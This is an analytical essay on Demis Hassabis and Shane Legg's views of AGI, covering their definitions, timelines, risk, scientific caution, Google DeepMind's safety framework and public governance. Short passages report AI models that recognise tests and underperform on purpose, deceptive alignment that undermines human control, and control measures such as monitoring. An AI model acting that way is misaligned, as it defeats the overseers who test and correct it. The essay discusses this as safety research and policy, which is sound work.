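# Google DeepMind's leaders on scientific caution, public deliberation and AGI

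## Who are Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and what do they mean by AGI?

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg are AI researchers who co-founded DeepMind, the London company that became Google DeepMind. For years both have argued that developers should approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of human thought, with the care of a scientific project, and that society as a whole should decide how to handle its consequences. Hassabis has also called for an international AGI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, and, since July 2026, for a US-led body to test the most capable models. They make these arguments while working at one of the companies competing to build AGI. How to interpret their arguments depends a good deal on what they mean by AGI, how soon they expect it and how dangerous they think it is.

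### The founders and their laboratory

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and a video game developer before he became a neuroscientist. His doctoral research found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory, also struggle to imagine new scenes (McDowell, 2026). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

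Legg, a New Zealander, has a background in theory. For his doctorate in Switzerland, he worked with the researcher Marcus Hutter and tried to define intelligence mathematically. He later held a post at University College London's Gatsby neuroscience unit. At DeepMind he led the work on AI safety, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, which reprints a 2017 news article.

Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. In *From academia to industry*, Legg (2014) described their plan to combine machine learning with neuroscience to create agents with general intelligence. Hassabis's pitch was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Their early investors included Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Google bought the company in early 2014, after the founders extracted a pledge against military use of its technology. In April 2023 Google merged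 DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under Hassabis's leadership. Fortune (2026) traces the reorganisation to the rise of ChatGPT and other competitors.

Hassabis was chief executive of the merged laboratory until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Legg is Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. Since September 2026, Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, have also directed the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI and society. Legg is its managing editor (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

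### Two bars for AGI

In an April 2025 interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Hassabis, as chief executive, described AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have". He added that others had watered the term down, sometimes to raise money. The founding essay of the DeepMind Institute, which he, Legg and Manyika wrote, uses nearly the same wording, with "the human brain" in place of "humans".

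Hassabis pairs the definition with a test of whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, on its own. The test is meant to show whether a system can find a question worth asking as well as answer one. He wants a system that could come up with a conjecture as good as the famous ones, not only prove someone else's.

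Legg took longer to arrive at a definition. In the early 2000s he suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a name for the old ambition of building machines that can do many different things. Neither of them knew that Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper. Legg meant it as the name of a field of study, but people soon began to ask when AGI would arrive. They were now using the phrase as the name of a thing, with no agreed definition.

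His own doctoral work had produced a candidate, in the form of a universal measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ it might act in. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. An agent scores well by doing well across many environments, which captures the idea of generality. But nobody can compute K in general, and its value depends on which reference computer runs the programs. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview from autumn 2023, Legg told Patel that the theory leaves this choice as a free parameter. He came to think that the natural way to settle it was to use human intelligence, in the sort of world humans live in, as the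 standard.

That is the origin of Legg's lower bar, "minimal AGI". In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a Google DeepMind podcast episode from December 2025, he defined it as an artificial agent that can "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people ...". A machine that only met a lower bar would still fail at things we expect of people, and a much higher bar would exclude many people too. "Full AGI" comes later, when AI can do everything human minds have achieved, including developing new physics and composing great symphonies. Beyond that is superintelligence, for which Legg says he has never found a definition without serious problems.

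Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The AI first takes a suite of perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team of people gets a month or two to find any ordinary mental task at which it fails, and they may look inside the system. If they find none, Legg would say that AGI is here for practical purposes. The test is demanding, but its result depends heavily on which tasks and people are chosen to define typical human performance.

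An AI system could meet Legg's standard for minimal AGI without meeting Hassabis's standard for AGI. Suppose an office assistant can learn an unfamiliar job over several months, tell which of two cars in a photograph is actually bigger, and pick up a card game invented that morning. Legg's hostile testers spend two months looking for a gap in its abilities and find none, so it is minimal AGI. Now suppose its makers train a copy on nothing later than 1911, and the copy explains Newton's physics competently but never comes close to the idea of curved spacetime. By Hassabis's standard the assistant is not AGI, although almost every human would fail the same test. Hassabis's AGI is therefore close to what Legg calls full AGI, and the two men could agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

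A system that excels at some tasks but is weak at others meets neither standard. In December 2025 Legg pointed out that models could speak some 150 languages but were poor at learning new skills over time and unreliable at counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to Constantin, and the Institute's directors wrote that current systems still failed at some basic tasks but that they expected those gaps to close soon.

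### When they expect it

Legg formed his forecast around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He concluded from it that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Anyone who found algorithms able to use it all would benefit, and better algorithms would in turn make the computers and data more valuable, drawing in more investment. He calculated that at some point in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected big things to start happening then. His prediction about data came true, but the step from there to AGI was always more of a hunch, and as late as December 2025 he put only even odds on it.

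On his blog at the end of 2011 he expressed the forecast as a log-normal distribution (a bell curve with a long tail to the right) with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Measured from that date, the distribution gives a 50% chance by about 2027 and a 90% chance by about 2036. In an interview the same year he was much less sure, giving a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median has hardly changed since. He repeated 50% by 2028 to Patel in 2023, joking that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and gave the same estimate in December 2025.

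Legg's record here is impressive, but his 2011 forecast was for "human level" AGI, which he did not define there. In December 2025, when the podcast's host asked him about the 2028 date, he specified that it was for minimal AGI and placed full AGI three to six years later. Being able to choose the lower bar afterwards makes it easier for him to stay consistent.

Hassabis has moved further. In 2015 he, Legg and Suleyman were telling people to calm down. To those who thought human-level AI might be just around the corner, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, answered "It's not", and said the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers". His later forecasts run as follows:

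- **April 2025**, as chief executive: perhaps five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035.
- **May 2026**, still chief executive: around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility, as he told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO*.
- **October 2026**, as chair and Alphabet's chief scientist: two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in a Wall Street Journal profile, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, summarised.

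Hassabis's estimates changed less steadily than the list suggests. The same profile says that earlier in 2026 he put AGI three to five years away, while Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer timeframes from his speeches that winter. Still, he clearly came to expect AGI sooner, and he has more or less stopped allowing for a slow arrival. Between April 2025 and October 2026, the early end of his range came forward by about a year and a half, and the late end by more than five years.

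On a common definition of AGI, Hassabis may now be the more aggressive forecaster, though Legg has that reputation. Legg's remarks in December 2025 put full AGI at around 2031 to 2034. Hassabis, whose definition is about as demanding, now expects it by 2029. He made his forecast ten months later, and Legg may have changed his since. Legg has said that when people's timelines differ from his, he often finds that they define AGI differently, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

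### How dangerous they think it is

Legg was worried about AI safety before DeepMind existed. On Halloween 2009 he ended a talk in London with what he called the Halloween Scenario. Wood (2009) wrote it up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg supposed that by the early 2020s powerful desktop computers would be common, and researchers would understand both deep neural networks and the way brains learn from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AI, and some would get access to the largest supercomputers of the day. An almost human-level program could suddenly far exceed that level, at a time when there would be "no practical theory" of how to make it safe. No such event happened in the early 2020s, but that does little to answer his worry that AI could become this capable before anyone knew how to make it safe.

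In the 2011 interview, a year after DeepMind's founding, the interviewer asked Legg how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but said it mattered a great deal whether this happened within a year of human-level AI or within a million years. For the one-year case he offered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Because the question assumed that somebody had built the AI badly, and a range that wide is close to a refusal to answer, this is a much weaker claim than the probability of doom that people sometimes take it to be. He was more definite in ranking AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He also feared that once the mainstream did start to worry, companies and governments might panic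 in secret and begin an arms race.

The three founders were calmer in their 2015 essay because they expected to have time. They wrote that a generation of hard research would give the field a chance to address the safety and ethical questions. If Hassabis's latest forecast is right, AGI will arrive about fourteen years after that essay, and eleven of those years have already passed.

The strongest statement that both men have signed is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind and Legg as its Chief AGI Scientist. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers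 of deep learning. The sentence gives no probability or date and commits nobody to any particular action, which helps explain how competitors could all agree to it.

Hassabis tends to avoid putting numbers on AI risk. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that he had two main worries. One is that people with bad intentions will use the technology for harm, so that a system built to find cures is used to find toxins. The other is that humans will lose control of AI as it becomes more autonomous and starts to improve itself. He noted that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree about whether AI would seek power by default. He called the risk significant but said that "we don't know enough about it yet to actually quantify the risk", which seems fair. He also said that the right answer was "somewhere in the middle", but that does not follow, since disagreement among experts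 is a reason for uncertainty and not evidence for the midpoint.

By late 2025, Legg said his main focus had shifted to what happens if AGI arrives and is reasonably safe: who gets the wealth, what work is for, and whether the machines are conscious. But he also said that no system can be 100% reliable, any more than surgery can, so developers have to test, monitor and be ready to withdraw a model. The Institute's founding essay of September 2026 still lists "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" among its concerns, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

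### Three claims to keep apart

From these beliefs Hassabis and Legg draw three conclusions, which they often run together in interviews.

One claim, about how laboratories ought to work, is that AGI needs scientific caution. If nobody can yet measure the risk, developers should do the research to measure it and deal with what they find before it causes an accident.

Another is that society should decide the terms on which AGI comes. For example, Legg told Patel in 2023 that engineers may be able to make an AI follow a set of ethical principles, but that which principles it should follow is "not a technical problem". He left that choice to society and ethicists.

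Finally, Hassabis thinks countries should cooperate. He says these systems can spread and affect people worldwide, wherever somebody builds them, so he wants international standards for how developers design and deploy them.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. Voters might knowingly choose a reckless programme. The US and China could agree on joint safety rules without asking either public. Google could test every model flawlessly for years without giving anyone outside the company a say in what it builds.

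## What does it mean to approach AGI with scientific caution?

For Hassabis, scientific caution means that developers should find out what a powerful AI system can do, and what could go wrong with it, before they release it. In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the commercial race began, he told Perrigo, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He was then chief executive of DeepMind, and TIME published the interview in January 2023. "Move fast and break things" was a Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release products first and fix the problems later. Hassabis compared some people in his field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, and said the rest of us are the guinea pigs.

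Hassabis made the same case in Toronto in October 2023, as chief executive of the newly merged Google DeepMind, saying the field should "use the scientific method" at such a pivotal moment (Public Policy Forum, *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'*, 2023). He gave more detail in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a dialogue with Manyika in the journal *Daedalus* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He said that using AI responsibly means testing systems rigorously, being careful about claims made for them, and thinking through the second-order effects of deploying them. It also means studying AI itself by experiment, using the results to choose guardrails, and then studying the guardrails. He contrasted this with a "hacker mentality" of building first and asking questions later. He called that approach "amazing for progress" and objected to it only for something as consequential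 as AI.

In another interview as chief executive, Hassabis said that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. In January 2026, when shortages of memory chips were holding the industry back, he said that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", as Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported. Neither remark committed Google to slowing down, since the race had already started and he hadn't chosen the delay.

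### The argument, premise by premise

Hassabis's case comes in pieces, spread over several years of interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The stakes of AGI are very high, and some mistakes could be impossible to undo.
2. Nobody knows how large the dangers are, and the experts disagree.
3. Controlled testing can reduce that uncertainty.
4. So developers should understand a system before they deploy it.

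The first premise rules out fixing things afterwards. In May 2026 Hassabis called AI a "species-level transition" that leaves "little margin for error" over the next decade, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). The premise holds even if disaster is unlikely, as long as one is possible and nobody could reverse it.

Hassabis's second premise is well founded. Around the time of his July 2026 proposal for a standards body, he said, "Nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here," as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*. But uncertainty alone does not favour waiting, because AI may also turn out to be fairly safe, in which case caution delays cures for no benefit. The usual reply is that people would still benefit from delayed cures, whereas humanity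 might never recover from losing control of its machines. That is a good reply, but people could die while waiting for those cures, and Hassabis's own hopes for AI in medicine imply that there could be many such deaths.

The third premise is true for some questions and doubtful for others. Testers can usually find out whether a model can write working malware. It is much harder to find out whether the model would seek power if it had a real opportunity, because nobody can safely give it one.

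Even if all three premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion, partly because waiting only prevents harm if other developers wait too. Hassabis faced this problem in early 2022, when DeepMind was ready to publish research called Chinchilla. It showed that many leading models had been trained inefficiently, and how developers could get more capability from the same computing power. He told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies could use the method to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been right, but every laboratory can reason the same way about almost any discovery, and if they all do, none will hold anything back.

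The other gap is the lack of a standard for how much testing is enough, since no amount produces complete understanding. Hassabis accepts that developers will never get this perfect and asks them to make "every possible effort", which is too vague to be much use in deciding whether to release a system.

### AlphaFold as the model

Hassabis cites AlphaFold as an example of what patient AI research can achieve. A protein is a string of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, far too many for any computer to check. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over three or four decades with expensive equipment. The system learned from these which shapes are plausible, so it could predict a new one within seconds. In about a year, DeepMind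 predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put them in a free database.

Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for three things in a scientific problem: an enormous space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. The last two also make a system like AlphaFold unusually easy to check. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP contest ask teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure. A wrong prediction has no effect until a biologist relies on it.

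A general agent differs from a protein predictor in almost every respect. Its users constantly give it new objectives, and most of these, such as running a company's accounts for a month, have no measured answer to compare its work with. It takes actions, so its errors can do damage before anyone reviews them. It may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's most powerful models, has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", which a report on a protein predictor would not need.

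A narrow scientific tool can still be dangerous. TIME noted in the same 2023 profile that researchers building an AI to design drugs found they could easily repurpose it to design deadly chemicals. AlphaFold is good evidence that careful research can produce something of great public value, but much weaker evidence that the same care would be enough for AGI, because much of what made AlphaFold easy to check came from the problem it was built to solve.

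### The technical plan

Legg's side of the argument is more technical. He is one of thirty authors of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2025. They are concerned with severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and they sort the risks by where the cause lies:

- Misuse, where a person tells an AI to do something harmful against its developer's wishes.
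- Misalignment, where an AI does something harmful that it knows its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes, where an AI causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks, where harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

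Most of the plan deals with misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would look for dangerous capabilities early and keep them away from people who would abuse them, through security, restricted access, monitoring and training the model to refuse. They want two lines of defence against misalignment. First, developers try to train a model that does what they intend, with other AI systems helping people to judge work too complex for them to judge alone. Second, in case this has failed, developers monitor and restrict the model much as a company would guard against an untrustworthy employee.

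All this rests on five assumptions. Developers will keep using roughly today's methods. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, but they could arrive by 2030. AI may speed up AI research. Capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them.

The assumption that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly matters most for scientific caution, because it would let a laboratory test each model, learn from the results and adjust its safeguards before the next. If the assumption is wrong, tests on the current model will reveal little about its successor. Legg's 2009 Halloween scenario depended on such a jump. Shah and colleagues do not quite rule one out, because they expect progress to be smooth only relative to inputs, which could grow very quickly if AI greatly speeds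 up research. A laboratory might then go through several generations of models in the time it now takes to study one.

Shah and colleagues also leave several risks outside their plan. They think ordinary safety engineering can deal with most mistakes, and they leave the novel dangers of superintelligence for future research. They set structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions, which one developer can't create. They also call technical work only half of the picture, because without shared standards competition could push every company to cut corners. Legg raised the problem of pace again in September 2026, when he told the Financial Times that capabilities were advancing very fast and must not get ahead of safety. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) summarised the interview in Chinese.

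### From caution to procedure

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is its attempt to turn this into rules. Such policies are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluation group, counted twelve companies that had published one. The current edition of Google DeepMind's is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). For a new model that knows a lot of biology, the process goes roughly as follows:

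1. Staff work out how an AI could contribute to a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and what it would need to be able to do. That gives them a Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk. For biological weapons, it is roughly the point at which the model would give real help to somebody with modest resources.
2. They test the model regularly as it develops. These are early-warning tests, with an alert threshold set below the critical level so that the alarm goes off while there is still time to prepare.
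3. If the model sets off the alarm, they draw up safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from thieves, who could otherwise copy the model and strip out its protections. Others limit what users can do with it, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring accounts.
4. They write a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A designated governance body inside the company has to approve it before broad deployment, as ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* explains.
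5. After release they keep monitoring, and revise the safeguards if new evidence turns up.

The alert threshold is the cleverest part of the design because it lets the company act on early signs of danger, accepting some false alarms to gain time. A company that waited for proof that its model could help build a weapon would already have the dangerous model on its servers, perhaps with weak security. The threshold only works if progress is gradual, since the company would get no warning if a model passed both levels between two tests.

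Google DeepMind has revised the framework several times:

- Version 1.0, of 17 May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents.
- Version 2.0, of 4 February 2025, added an approach to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. AGORA also lists its procedures for detecting and monitoring this.
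- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), of 22 September 2025, added harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It also extended the safety review to large deployments inside the company of models that are very good at AI research.
- Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels. These sit below the critical levels and trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks.

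The change on internal deployment corrected a weakness. A model that automates AI research could speed up the development of its successors without any customer using it, so a procedure that begins at public release would start too late.

The new security standard is a more modest step. RAND, a research institute, grades the security of AI models from 1 to 5, where level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. Google DeepMind moved from level 2 to 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. Level 2+ is still well below the levels RAND designed with governments in mind. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) reports that the higher standard covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

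The procedure can delay a product, at least when the company chooses to wait. Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September. The safety report that followed covers critical and tracked levels and testing by outside organisations.

But Google makes every important decision. It chooses the thresholds and the tests, and its own governance body decides whether the safety case is good enough. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported for a Russian technology site in August that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, would move in September from DeepMind to the Google division responsible for public policy and government relations. The move may give them some distance from the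 people who build the models. But it also puts them in a department that exists to represent Google's interests, which is an odd place for a team that may have to recommend against a launch.

### What testing cannot settle

Suppose a laboratory could measure risk perfectly and found that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people by one in 100,000, or ten expected deaths a year. The same model would speed up medical research enough to save 500 lives a year. Someone who cares only about the total number of lives saved would release it. Someone else might object that the people at risk from the epidemic never agreed to it, or that no company should add any risk of a catastrophe that large. They accept the same measurements, so another experiment wouldn't help resolve their disagreement.

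Scientists are the right people to estimate the risks, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. This seriously limits scientific caution as a way to make decisions. Google DeepMind (2025), in its announcement of version 3.0, described a risk assessment process that includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Making such judgements openly is better than hiding them inside a test score, but the company making them still earns money from the release.

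Some harms also appear only when a great many people use a system. Hassabis's original example of carelessness was Facebook, which TIME described as unprepared for disinformation and incitement to genocide on a platform that had grown to 3 billion users. A few months of laboratory testing would probably have missed much of that, because the harm depended on how many people used the platform and what they did to each other. OpenAI has long argued for releasing models gradually, so that developers and the public can learn from real use while the systems are still fairly weak.

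A limited release, like the first one for Argon, is a sensible compromise because developers see how people use the model while few are exposed to it. That should catch problems that show up in small groups, such as a safeguard that ordinary users can get around. It won't reveal much about what happens to schools or the job market once everybody has the model. Managing those effects depends on whether a company watches closely after release and is willing to withdraw a product that people have come to rely on.

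### Should regulation wait too?

In October 2026 Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, told the Wall Street Journal that regulating AI too early is a mistake, but two Chinese translations of his remarks differ. In the version from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026), he says that legislating in a hurry, before people properly understand the technology, almost inevitably produces the wrong regulation, which is worse than none. In 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), he says it is completely wrong to regulate now what we do not yet fully understand. Only in the second version does he clearly oppose any regulation at this stage.

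Three months earlier, Hassabis had seemed impatient for oversight. In July, as chief executive, he proposed a US-led body to which frontier labs would voluntarily give their models for testing up to 30 days before release. He wanted it in place within "months", ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Under the proposal, testing would later become mandatory. The Decoder reported that the body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

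The two positions can be partly reconciled. A body that tests models and keeps updating its tests would produce the understanding that Hassabis thinks legislators lack, and it could change its methods faster than a parliament can amend a statute. McDowell reported that Hassabis had called for something like this in May, "smart regulation" that is "fleet-footed" enough to keep up. On this reading, his October complaint was about rigid laws written in haste.

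The mandatory stage is harder to fit in, since it would presumably have to be required by law. Hassabis also expects AGI within two to three years, so if legislators have to wait until they understand the technology, it may arrive before they can act.

He also wants both developers and legislators to hold back when they don't understand a system, but restraint by legislators leaves developers free to go ahead. This works only if developers restrain themselves, and he has been complaining since 2022 that some do not. He could answer that a company can withdraw a bad model much faster than a legislature can repeal a bad law. But that answer applies only to harms that stop when the model is switched off, and his case for caution rests on harms that might continue.

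His colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan have suggested a way round the problem. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute in September 2026, they criticised what they saw as a worrying decline in the transparency of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They argued that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep their models' reasoning readable, and that regulation could help, according to 凤凰网科技. Legislators would not need to understand AGI to pass such a rule, which would protect one of the ways researchers hope to understand it.

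Hassabis is not against regulation in general. In mid-October he called for the right balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). On 1 December he publicly backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's views and called AI regulation and governance very important, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). Neither statement would help a legislature judge when it understands enough to act.

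## What do they want society to decide, and by what means?

Hassabis and Legg mostly want society to decide what life should be like after AGI arrives, including how to share the wealth and what people should live for. They have said much less about who should decide whether to build AGI, or how much danger the public should accept on the way. They usually call for wide discussion and leave open who would make the final decision.

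### What they have said

Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, discussed international cooperation at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The US and the UK had refused to sign the summit's communique on AI safety. According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, but thought it would take governments, companies, academics and civil society.

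While discussing diversity in AI development, he also said that when developers deploy a technology, "you want the people that are being affected to have a say". His point was that including varied voices matters even more at deployment than in research. A company could go some way towards that without public control, by hiring a more varied product team.

In the same interview he asked "what do we want the world to be like" after AGI, if developers get everything right. He wanted economists, philosophers and social scientists to spend more time on this, and was surprised that so few people were discussing it even though AGI might be close.

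Legg has made that question his main work. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he said that people now contribute mental and physical labour in return for access to the economy's resources, and that this arrangement may stop working. He expects the economy to produce far more, so the difficulty will be sharing out what it produces. His rule of thumb is that AI will be able to compete for any job a person can do entirely over the internet with an ordinary laptop. A software team that once needed 100 engineers might need 20 within a few years. Plumbers should be safe for longer, because a robot would have to be able to do the work more cheaply than they do.

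Legg told the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, that every department, from law to medicine, needed to work out what cheap and capable machine intelligence would mean for its subject. He also thinks the general public is often ahead of the experts. People outside the technology industry ask him how a system that speaks more languages than they do, and explains their tax return, is not intelligent, while specialists like to feel that their own field is too deep for a machine. That is a good reason to bring the public into the discussion, but Legg mainly asks for more work by specialists.

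Hassabis's best-known statement on the subject comes at the end of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay he wrote while still chief executive. He asked what economic models would help everyone thrive when goods are no longer scarce, what values people want to live by, and how the human condition might change. He wrote that these questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone" and that every part of society would have to help answer them.

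The passage is narrower than the quotation alone might suggest, because Hassabis introduced these as further questions that would remain "even if we solve these hard technical challenges". For the technical challenges, he wanted rigorous science and "the best minds". His distinction seems to place the question of how much risk is acceptable among the technical challenges, although it is as much a question of values as how to share wealth.

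Some of his other remarks are about individuals and have little to do with collective decisions. He told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that people shouldn't become a "passive recipient of the technology", The Stanford Daily reported. He was saying that people should keep their own sense of meaning and choose what to focus their lives on, which they could do even if nobody had consulted the public about AI.

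### Being heard and having the power to decide

"Having a say" can mean several things. Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant beside a town.

- **Consultation** means that the company hears the residents. It holds a public meeting, takes notes and may then build exactly what it had planned.
- **Deliberation** means that people reason about the plan together. A hundred residents might spend three weekends questioning engineers and doctors, and some would change their minds.
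- **Consent** means that the company needs the residents' agreement. If they vote no, it cannot build.
- **Authority** means that the residents decide. Through their council they might choose a smaller plant, a park or nothing at all.

Unlike the rest, deliberation describes how well people discuss a question, not how much power they have over it. The hundred residents could deliberate well and still be ignored, and voters could decide a referendum after a month of hearing little but slogans. So when Hassabis calls for every part of society to come together, he could be asking for the public to have anything from almost no power to a great deal.

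Consent is also harder to apply to AGI than to a chemical plant. If every person on Earth had to agree, one person could block a technology that might cure millions. Societies also don't normally ask for everyone's agreement before imposing a risk. People who live under a flight path, for example, never individually agreed to it. In practice, consent would have to come through representatives such as parliaments, and it matters a great deal which ones. The US Congress can speak for Americans, but Hassabis says AGI will affect the entire planet.

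The table compares whom Hassabis and Legg have named for five decisions with who makes those decisions now.

| Decision | Whom they name | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build AGI | Nobody | AI companies and their investors, unless a government forbids it |
| When to release it | Affected people should "have a say"; later, a Standards Body would test models | Mostly the developer |
| How much risk to accept | Technical experts, with an international consensus on the most serious risks | Mostly the developer, under its own safety policy |
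| How to share the gains | Economists, other scholars and society as a whole | Governments, through taxes and spending; companies, through prices and what they give away |
| What values to live by | Every part of society | People, for their own lives; developers, for how their models behave |

In these statements, neither Hassabis nor Legg asks the public to decide whether AGI should be built. Hassabis wrote in July 2026 of using the "precious window before AGI arrives" to shape it, taking its arrival for granted. Legg came closest to raising the possibility of stopping, in December 2025, but he treated it as a problem for safety research and didn't ask whether people would want to stop if they could. He said that if competition around the world means "we can't stop the development towards superintelligence", researchers must think hard about how to make a superintelligence ethical.

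The founders of DeepMind decided for themselves to pursue AGI in 2010, with a couple of million dollars of funding. According to McDowell's transcript, Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he would have found some way to work on AGI, in academia or elsewhere, even if things had not worked out. This was an ordinary decision for a scientist in 2010, when hardly anyone thought the project would succeed. The case for asking the public grew much stronger once the founders began to say that AGI was a few years away and might be very dangerous.

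Hassabis and Legg could point out that democracies already have authority over AGI research. Parliament or Congress could ban it at any time, and voters could elect people who promise to do so. That authority matters, but it only helps people who live where the laboratories are, and governments can hardly use it well if they don't know what the companies are building. Hassabis also warned legislators in October 2026 against regulating too early, which makes it harder for him to rely on their power to intervene.

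His position on release has become more definite. In February 2025 he wanted affected people to have a say but did not describe how. By July 2026 he was proposing his standards body, whose tests would eventually be mandatory. This would move some authority from the developer to a body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he did not mention seats for workers, patients or ordinary citizens.

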